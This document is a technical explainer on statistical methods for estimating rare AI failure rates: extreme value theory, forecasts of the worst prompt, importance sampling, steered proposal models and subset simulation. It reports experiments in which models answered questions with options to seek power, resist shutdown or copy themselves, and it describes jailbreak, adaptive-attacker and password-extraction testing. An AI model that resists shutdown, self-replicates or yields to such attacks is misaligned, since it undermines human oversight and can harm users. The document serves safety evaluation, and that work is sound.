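A count of failures uses only whether each conversation failed. A tester who also measures how close each conversation came to failing can learn something about how likely failures are, even from a test without any. Engineers who build sea walls have the same problem. They may have fifty years of tide records and need to know how high the water rises once in a thousand years. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how likely even larger ones are.

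### Why extremes take only a few shapes

The largest of 10,000 random draws is also the largest of 100 batch maxima, each taken from 100 draws. So if the maxima approach a limiting distribution as batches grow, the maximum of several draws from that distribution must have the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. Only three families of distributions have this property. Maxima approach the Gumbel family for normal and exponential distributions, the Fréchet family for distributions whose tails fall off as a power law, and the Weibull family for many distributions with a hard upper limit.

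In the exponential case, a single draw exceeds ln n + x with probability e⁻ˣ/n, so all n draws stay below that level with probability (1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e⁻ˣ), the Gumbel distribution.

Keeping only the maximum of each batch wastes data, so analysts often use every value above a high threshold. For the same broad class of distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

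P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail thins. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, which is common in records of financial losses. A negative ξ gives a tail that ends σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

### How much depends on the shape

Suppose the assistant recommends more than 1.2 times the correct dose of a drug in one conversation in 1,000, and σ is 0.08. A recommendation of twice the correct dose is 10σ above the threshold of 1.2. The figures in the table come from multiplying the formula by 1/1,000 and applying the result to the assistant's 10 million conversations a day.

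| Shape ξ | Probability of a double dose | On the assistant's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | never |
| −0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | one every 105 days |
| 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | one every two days |
| 0.1 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 a day |
| 0.3 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 98 a day |

With ξ = −0.2, the tail ends at 5σ, or 1.6 times the correct dose, so the formula gives a double dose zero probability. All five curves have the same threshold and scale, and a modest sample would not be enough to distinguish neighbouring curves.

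The usual large-sample approximation to the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. A test of 100,000 conversations would supply about 100 such values. If the estimate of ξ were zero, its 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.2, and the probability of a double dose could range from zero to 4 × 10⁻⁶, even with σ known exactly. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 10 million conversations, and the probability could still range from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

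Lowering the threshold gives more data, but ordinary values then influence the fit and the Pareto formula may no longer hold. If the formula holds above one threshold, it also holds above every higher one with the same ξ. Analysts therefore refit the distribution at a series of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the estimate of ξ stays steady. They also plot the average excess against the threshold, which gives a straight line where the formula holds. Both checks require judgement, because the plots become erratic at high thresholds, where few data points remain.

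An estimate can be poor even when the limiting shape is correct. The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but its tail thins out faster than any exponential. An exponential tail that matches its height and slope at the one-in-1,000 point overstates the probability 10σ further out by a factor of 67, where σ is the exponential's scale parameter.

### Scoring prompts that did not fail

Many failures of a chat model have no natural scale, unlike a dose, because the model either gives dangerous instructions or refuses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's refusals) that fails in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts. In the tests, the jailbreak appears to fail completely every time.

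Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, distinguish these attempts by each prompt's elicitation probability p (its chance of producing the failure), which they turn into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1. The researchers score m test prompts, sort them, and estimate from each score's rank what fraction S of prompts would score higher. They then fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares. To forecast the worst of n prompts in use, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

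ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting ψ(n) back into a probability gives the forecast. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the extrapolation follows a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter of its current value each time the prompts become ten times rarer.

| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
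|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | forecast |
| 1 million | 0.003 | forecast |
| 10 million | 0.013 | forecast |

The worst prompt in a day of the assistant's traffic would have about a 1.3% chance of causing a failure. With only ten scores, the slope of the line has a typical error of at least a third, so the forecast could be anywhere between 0.2% and 5%.

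Fitting a straight line fixes ξ at zero in the generalised Pareto distribution, so the method assumes the shape instead of estimating it. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by the limit theorem for maxima, although the theorem also allows the other two families. They also draw an analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls linearly as the logarithm of computing power grows. They leave testing the other families to later work.

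### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract instructions. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their untuned base versions. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes a single pass through the model.

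A second set of experiments was about misaligned actions. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which uses all the test scores instead of the highest ten. Errors in the table are average absolute errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

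| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a cutoff | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above a cutoff | 1.05 | 4.1 |

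The straight line was more accurate in every comparison in the table, although the two methods were about equal at forecasting the worst system prompt when the researchers combined answers to ten questions. Its errors on misuse were still large. Worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

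The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because the starting probabilities were high, which leaves little room for error on a logarithmic scale. When no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

A fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. Angell and colleagues make this criticism and estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. Jones and colleagues had tried something similar on a smaller scale by drawing 100 or more answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searching them for the keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that no other prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt.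 This is the best evidence that the method works for real answers, but it covers at most 10,000 prompts and only behaviours common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

The researchers also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

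### The worst prompt and the average rate

A worst-prompt forecast concerns a single prompt, whereas the replays in the previous section estimate an average over all traffic, so the two can suggest different levels of risk. In the example, the elicitation probability averaged over the whole curve is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation. At the assistant's traffic, that is about one failure every three days, even though the day's worst prompt has only a 1.3% chance of causing one.

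About four-fifths of those failures would come from prompts with elicitation probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Fewer than one prompt in 4,000 has a probability that high, so a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none. Averaging the probabilities in such a test would typically give an estimate of a few times 10⁻⁹, about a tenth of the true rate.

To forecast the chance of at least one failure, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for rarer ones. They then combine these probabilities with the product formula from the first section. They found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. A developer who wants to find and block the most dangerous prompt needs the worst-prompt forecast, while the number of people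 harmed depends on the average elicitation probability. Parulekar and Liu, whose method estimates single rare probabilities, suggest using such estimates as inputs to these forecasts.

### Errors on a straight tail and a curved one

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an independent study, analysed the sources of error in worst-prompt forecasts. It used harmless behaviours because repeating the hazardous-material experiment could have meant releasing dangerous material.

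The forecasts have some error even if the tail is perfectly straight. With 44 test prompts, 891 prompts in use and a line fitted to the top ten scores, the typical error is as large as that from misjudging the number of prompts in use by a factor of 25. The forecasts are also too high on average, matching the worst score from 2.7 times as many prompts as intended, mainly because the method underestimates how rare the top test scores are. Correcting the assumed rarities removes this bias but leaves most of the scatter.

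The upward bias helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of the level that one prompt in n exceeds would be lower than the actual maximum of n prompts 63% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on the method's settings.

If the tail is curved, the straight line forecasts too high or too low, depending on the curve. The researchers tested this on the public WildChat conversations, using the probability that a small model opens its reply with an offensive word. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores have a ceiling, in which case a straight line eventually forecasts a higher probability of failure than any prompt can produce.

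Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but makes curvature matter more, and no fixed number of scores suits every behaviour. For the length of the replies, whose tail was almost a straight line, the average error passed through zero at about 80 scores. For a measure of how improbable the replies were under the model, the error grew almost sixfold as the number of scores rose from 10 to 500.

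The most worrying result came from WildChat prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecasts for every model were too low at some deployment sizes. The median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246 across models, with no clear trend by model size. These figures come from only 44 test prompts and, for each model, the deployment size with the worst result. They show that serious underestimates occur on natural prompts, but they are a poor guide to the typical error in a larger test.

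### Failures that lie off the curve

Extrapolation assumes that the failures nobody has seen lie on the same line as the near-failures in the test. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 uses a new street name for a drug, and the assistant mistakes it for a harmless substance 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such conversation, in which case the fitted line would be the same as if these conversations never happened. They would cause ten failures a day on top of the forecast of one every three days.

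By the rule of three, the tester would need 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the new name. Extrapolation can replace a large sample only when the test already contains the relevant kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment in which the test could miss a kind of prompt that appears in use. The model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts in use usually contained at least one. The forecast leak probabilities were typically off by 1.8 orders of magnitude. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and the prompts in use contained the others, the error rose to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution can correct for curvature, but they point out that it doesn't correct for a missing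 kind of prompt.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they did not study changes in the kinds of queries. Their experiments could hardly have revealed problems caused by such changes, because the test prompts and the prompts they made forecasts for came from the same generator. Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen queries have a similar limit, because both sides of their data split contained rewordings of the same 309 questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests building tests from past traffic or a small beta release, but these tests, like OpenAI's replays, would contain no examples of new kinds of use.

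Comparing old and new traffic can miss changes in the worst cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their one-in-n worst case, because a change affecting two prompts in n is enough. A developer would therefore need a limit on how much more common high-scoring prompts could become. If the limit were ten times as common, the developer could allow for the change by forecasting for ten times as many prompts, though the forecast would still have its usual errors.

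The same reasoning applies to attackers. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt, but a real attacker can keep the prompts that come closest to working and modify them. If that made every high-scoring prompt 1,000 times as common, the forecast for the assistant's worst prompt would rise from 1.3% to 16%. An attacker who invents a technique absent from the test could make some prompts more common by an unlimited factor, and no increase in n would account for that.

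Jones and colleagues discuss searching directly for prompts that cause failures, which could reveal such techniques. They see this as a complement to forecasting, and note that a search may find failures too rare to matter or cover the wrong prompts. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as it rises. This would warn of a gradual change, but not of a new attack that works on its first attempt, which would appear in the data only once it had caused a failure.

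## Importance sampling of rare failures

Extrapolation estimates how often a product fails from cases where it came close to failing. In importance sampling, a tester instead changes the model, or the situations it encounters, so that real failures become common, then corrects the count to estimate the original failure rate.

### Deriving the correction

Let P(x) be the probability of an outcome x in real use, where x can be a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation. Let f(x) be 1 if the outcome is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all outcomes. The tester now chooses a proposal distribution Q, a substitute under which failures are common, and multiplies and divides each term by Q(x):

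p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from Q. Each failure counts with the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the proposal. After n draws from Q, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Each term has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. This requires only that Q give nonzero probability to every failure that P can produce.

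The assistant's model gives a dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁷. If a proposal makes every dangerous answer a million times more likely, 10% of draws are failures, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶. A thousand draws contain about 100 failures, so the estimate is about 100 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷, with a typical error of 9.5%. Direct sampling needs about a billion runs for the same precision.

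### What makes a proposal good

The ideal proposal, Q(x) = P(x)f(x)/p, produces only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every draw then has weight p, so a single draw gives p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but a tester can try to approximate it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of a real proposal into two parts:

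(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of draws that fail, and D measures how unequal the weights of the failing draws are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). In the example, r is 0.1 and D is zero, so the bracket equals 9. If D were 9 instead, the bracket would equal 99, and the tester would need eleven times as many draws.

The effective sample size translates unequal weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted draws:

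(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of 100 failures with equal weights is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only 3.9, because one failure supplies about half of the total weight.

Long answers make the weights unequal. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is also a product, with one ratio per token. If each ratio typically differs from 1 by 10%, independently of the others, the average squared weight grows by 1% per token. Ten thousand draws are then equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted draws for answers of 100 tokens, 69 for answers of 500 tokens, and less than one for answers of 1,000 tokens. A proposal for long answers therefore has to produce the failure while staying very close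 to the original model at almost every token.

### A wrong estimate with a small error

Suppose the assistant can recommend a lethal dose in two ways. It misplaces a decimal point with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷ per conversation, and it confuses two drugs with similar names with probability 10⁻⁷. Together these errors cause ten failures a day. A tester who knows only about the name confusion builds a proposal from examples of it. Name confusion then occurs in 10% of draws from this proposal, but a misplaced decimal point occurs in only one in a billion.

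In 10,000 draws, the tester sees about 1,000 confused names, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, and reports a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. This estimate is ten times too low, but the tester cannot detect that from the data. The apparent error is 3%, and the effective sample size of the failures is the full 1,000 because the weights are equal.

The method is still unbiased, but only because rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average. There is a one-in-100,000 chance that the draws include a misplaced decimal point. That one draw would have a weight of 900 and raise the estimate to 0.09. Counting these overestimates, the true error is about 285 times the quantity being estimated.

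Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high however badly a proposal covers the failures it has missed. They also saw systematic underestimates in practice. Their estimates for one odd string of letters, which a small model produces with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, varied widely and were mostly too low. Yet their method improved most on direct sampling for this string, as judged by the usual measure, mean squared relative error. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the average that this measure takes, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801.

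A common precaution is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal, creating a "defensive mixture". If a tenth of the draws come from the original, no weight can exceed 10, so a single draw can no longer badly distort the estimate. But the tester is still unlikely to see the misplaced decimal points. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 33 million draws from the mixture, compared with 3.3 million from the original model alone. Another routine check is that the weights of all draws average about 1. This would not reveal the problem either, because the missing failures make up less than a millionth of all conversations.

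Building a second proposal from a different starting point is more useful. One built from decimal errors would give an estimate of 9 × 10⁻⁷, and its disagreement with the first estimate would show that at least one proposal had missed something. Drawing half the sample from each proposal would then cover both kinds of failure, but it would still miss any kind that neither proposal reaches.

### Simulated driving and the cross-entropy method

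Self-driving cars were an early large application. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a car controlled by a neural network on a simulated motorway. They trained models of the other drivers on traffic recordings from the US Department of Transportation, and these models defined the ordinary traffic distribution P. They then searched for a proposal distribution that would produce dangerous traffic more often than P did.

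Their search used the cross-entropy method, which requires a score for how dangerous each run was. They used the shortest time to collision. The tester runs a batch of simulations, takes the most dangerous runs (usually between 1% and 20% of the batch), and shifts the proposal to make conditions like those in the selected runs more common. The worst runs in the next batch are then closer to a crash. The tester repeats this until the worst runs reach the level of danger that counts as a failure. At each shift, the weights P(x)/Q(x) correct for sampling the batch from a skewed distribution.

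The method is named after the quantity that each shift tries to minimise, which measures how far the proposal is from the ideal one. The tester cannot sample from the ideal proposal but can estimate this distance from weighted draws. The search covers only a chosen family of distributions, so the result is the best member of that family and may still be a poor proposal.

O'Kelly and colleagues produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. They did not need to know how the car's software worked, because the weights depend only on the probabilities of the traffic conditions. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model, and the recordings contained no information about how people behave around self-driving cars.

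The work has had several successors. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists a 2019 follow-up by Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, and earlier importance sampling for lane changes. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) applied deep importance sampling to autonomous vehicles. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a 2026 method by Dietrich and colleagues. The method first fits a statistical model that takes little compute to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then concentrates tests near that boundary while keeping some ordinary tests.

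Dietrich and colleagues' method also gives an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, which is more useful than an estimate alone when deciding whether to approve a product. In simulations of cruise control and drone flight, the bounds were tighter than those from direct sampling. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, stresses that such a bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are right.

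### Differences among models above 99.9%

The cross-entropy method also works on prompts, if the tester can write down each prompt's probability. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school maths problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Each model answered a problem several times, and they counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

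Failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b-low, a small OpenAI model on its lowest reasoning setting, made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method starts by drawing every value with equal probability. After each round, it moves the probability of each value in a slot a tenth of the way towards that value's weighted share of the failures. If 2/7 accounted for 82% of the failures in every round, it would appear in more than half of the problems after ten rounds.

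On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, yet their failure rates differed by a factor of 2.4.

| Model | Wrong majority answers per million problems |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b-low | 254 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 328 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 614 |

In a test of 1,000 problems, any one of the models would more likely than not make no mistakes. These failure rates are for majority votes among 16 answers, which remove many random slips, so a product that answers only once would usually fail more often. The paper's title refers to 99.999% reliability, but most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues estimated with errors of around 1% were between 0.01% and 0.1%.

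The savings varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite needed 156 times fewer runs on a template where 81% of its errors shared a single value. On another template, where it failed 2.6% of the time and the errors were spread out, there was no saving. The median saving across 17 pairings of model and template was a factor of about 4.6, with the largest majority votes and a tenth of the original distribution mixed in. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best budget for tuning the proposal after seeing the results.

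Real users do not fill in templates, so nobody can write down the probability of each prompt they might type. A developer with a log of old conversations can avoid this problem, because drawing from the log at random gives every conversation the same probability. Williams and colleagues' suggestion to skew their replays towards dangerous conversations relies on knowing that probability.

For the assistant, a classifier might flag 1% of conversations as risky, and a tester might draw half of the sample from those. Each flagged conversation then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each unflagged one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The table gives the number of runs needed to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to within 10%.

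| Share of failures in flagged conversations | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 million |
| 99% | 40 million |
| 90% | 220 million |
| No skewing | 1 billion |

If the classifier misses a tenth of the failures, most of the saving disappears, because each missed failure has 99 times the weight of a flagged one. Skewing the sample reduces computing and grading more than it reduces the traffic needed. Even in the best case, the tester needs 10 million flagged conversations, which take 100 days of the assistant's traffic to collect.

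### Steering a model towards harmful answers

A chat model can also fail on a fixed prompt because it samples its words at random. Here P is the model's own distribution of answers, and the proposal has to be another model. Angell and colleagues make one by steering a copy of the original, which means shifting its internal activity towards a pattern associated with some behaviour, without retraining it. The steered copy gives harmful answers more often.

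If the steering is too strong, the copy's harmful answers no longer resemble those the original would give, and the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues use two more settings to keep the copy close to the original. They blend the two models' probabilities at each token, and after a certain number of tokens they let the original finish the answer, so every later ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. They chose the steering strength and these two settings by the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, then used the same proposal for every query.

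The first section gave the share of 313 harmful requests that got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, under greedy decoding and in 10,000 random samples. The table adds results for the four other open models that Angell and colleagues tested.

| Model | Greedy answer | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
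| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per request, but to more requests when there were 1,000.

The right-hand column is very sensitive to errors by the grader, a small language model. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. The figure for Olmo-3-7B implies that the grader wrongly flags at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers, but the rate could be higher for other models.

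Importance sampling reproduced the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The researchers also tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, using two models and 20 leading questions for each trait. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

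This agreement is weak evidence at the lowest probabilities. When a harmful answer has a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain on average one such answer, so the reference value is uncertain by about 100%. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, the ones a developer would most want to check.

This matters for the rewording experiment, where many estimates are far lower. The table shows results for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

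| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.14 |

Angell and colleagues sampled answers directly for rewordings with high estimates, and harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted. Nobody has checked the low estimates this way. The estimate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B cannot be exactly right, because random sampling at the setting they used gives every possible answer some probability. They used a single proposal distribution for all the requests, and it may have missed the ways some models fail on some of them.

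Since rewording alone can change the risk so much, Angell and colleagues used estimates for many queries to forecast the risk on new ones. If a share s of queries have a probability of harm above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Estimates on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings predicted this chance well for the other 70%. For thresholds that no test query exceeds, s must be estimated with extreme value theory, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

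### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build and tune their proposal, and these are hard to find when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training a copy of the model to make the failure more likely. The training signal can be broader than the failure itself. If the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward any delete command, because the failure cannot happen without one. A signal that is too broad wastes draws, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure makes the estimate too low without any sign of the error, as described above.

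Training only towards the failure would make the copy repeat a few easy versions of it. The researchers therefore add a penalty that grows as the copy's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. During training, the program strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size is below a target and weakens it when it is above. After 300 training steps, the researchers freeze the copy and draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

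They tested the method on 319 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹. In most of these events, a particular token appeared within 10 to 50 tokens. At every position in an ordinary run, the model computes a probability for each token it might write next, so the researchers could add up the target token's probabilities until it first appeared. Each run therefore contributes to the independent estimate even if the target never appears. For the rarest events, these estimates had errors of only about 1%. Other events required three particular words or a high score from a profanity classifier.

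The researchers measured error in orders of magnitude and reported the level that 95% of repeated estimates stay within. An error of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The table shows the samples needed to reach an error of 1 on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. The last column shows the saving in computing time after counting the time spent on training.

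| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from trained copy | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
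| Three common words in order, within 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | none |

The direct-sampling figures are close to 3/p, the rule of three, because a useful direct estimate needs at least one failure. For the common event in the last row, training made the method need about 59 times as many samples as direct sampling. The method's advantage grows at low probabilities mainly because direct sampling needs more samples as failures become rarer.

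With only 128 draws after training, the error for single-token events rarer than 10⁻⁷ was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. With that precision, a developer could tell whether the assistant fails about once a day or once a year, but not whether a repair has halved the rate.

Event probabilities were harder to estimate for Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, than for GPT-2 Small. Comparable 10-token events required 1,445 samples for Gemma-2 and 349 for GPT-2 Small. Events that can happen in many ways were also harder to estimate. For example, three words in any order were harder than three words in a fixed order. A lethal dose recommendation can take far more forms, so its probability would probably be even harder to estimate.

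The cross-entropy method had worked for traffic and maths problems, but it gave no measurable saving on the 50-token events in this study. A proposal for traffic adjusts a limited set of conditions, and one for maths problems adjusts a handful of slots, but a proposal for text has to adjust the probability of every possible next token after every possible beginning.

### From test events to real failures

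None of these experiments confirms an estimate for a realistic harmful answer at a rate near the assistant's 10⁻⁷. Angell and colleagues studied realistic harm, but direct sampling could check their estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴. Yang and colleagues checked estimates down to about 10⁻⁹, but only for artificial events in two small models and in texts of at most 50 tokens. They also gave their method an informative training signal each time, which a developer looking for an unfamiliar failure would not have.

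Real products also produce longer outputs. Angell and colleagues tested models that answer without reasoning first, in a single exchange. They explain how to extend the method to long reasoning and multi-turn conversations. The weight then includes a ratio for every token of the reasoning and of every reply, and a conversation also requires a simulated user. They have not tested whether the weights stay usable at such lengths.

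Limited access to the model is another obstacle. Steering and retraining both require the model's weights (its internal parameters), and the correction requires the probability of every token in an answer. Developers have the weights and these probabilities, but outside auditors of closed models usually don't. Auditors can still reweight prompts if they know how likely each prompt is, as Kim and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Wu and Hilton also reweight inputs, but they find them using the network's gradients, so their samplers belong with the methods that use a network's internals.

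Finally, a proposal is tuned to one definition of failure. If the developer decides that advice to combine two dangerous drugs should also count, a proposal tuned to wrong doses may hardly ever produce it. The old draws would then give a low estimate for the new definition, with the same misleadingly small error as in the decimal-point example. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They avoid it by sampling only from the original model and giving more of the computing budget to partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

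## Reaching rare failures in stages

Importance sampling makes failures common by changing the distribution that a tester samples from. Another approach keeps the original distribution and works towards a failure through progressively worse cases. Engineers call this approach subset simulation, and statisticians call it adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

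### Multiplying common steps

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains the staged approach with coin tosses. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but each further head has a probability of one half, which is easy to measure.

To divide up an AI failure in the same way, a tester needs a severity score that rises as cases get worse, and a series of thresholds. Let F₁ be the event that the score passes the first threshold, F₂ that it passes the second, and so on up to F_m, the failure itself. Each event lies inside the one before, so

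P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

Suppose the assistant fails when it recommends at least twice the correct dose of a drug, which happens in one conversation in 10 million. The score is the recommended dose divided by the correct one. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the input distribution, run the assistant and score each answer.
2. Set the threshold at the score that a tenth of the cases reach, and keep those 100 cases.
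3. Grow each survivor into a chain of ten cases. At each step, change the latest prompt slightly and run the assistant again. If the new score is below the threshold, discard the change and count the previous case again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new set of 1,000 until at least a tenth of the cases are failures.
5. Multiply a tenth for every threshold passed on the way by the share of failures in the last set.

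The table uses invented thresholds.

| Level | Dose that a tenth of cases reach | Estimated share of all conversations | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 times the correct dose | 10⁻¹ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10⁻² | 1,900 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 10⁻³ | 2,800 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 10⁻⁵ | 4,600 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 5,500 |
| 7 | 2.0 (failure) | 10⁻⁷ | 6,400 |

Step 3 also needs a rule, usually Metropolis–Hastings, to stop the chains from drifting towards prompts that users rarely send. When the program is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, it accepts a change that makes a prompt half as likely under the input distribution only half the time. The tester must therefore know how likely prompts are relative to each other, which is hard to work out for real user traffic.

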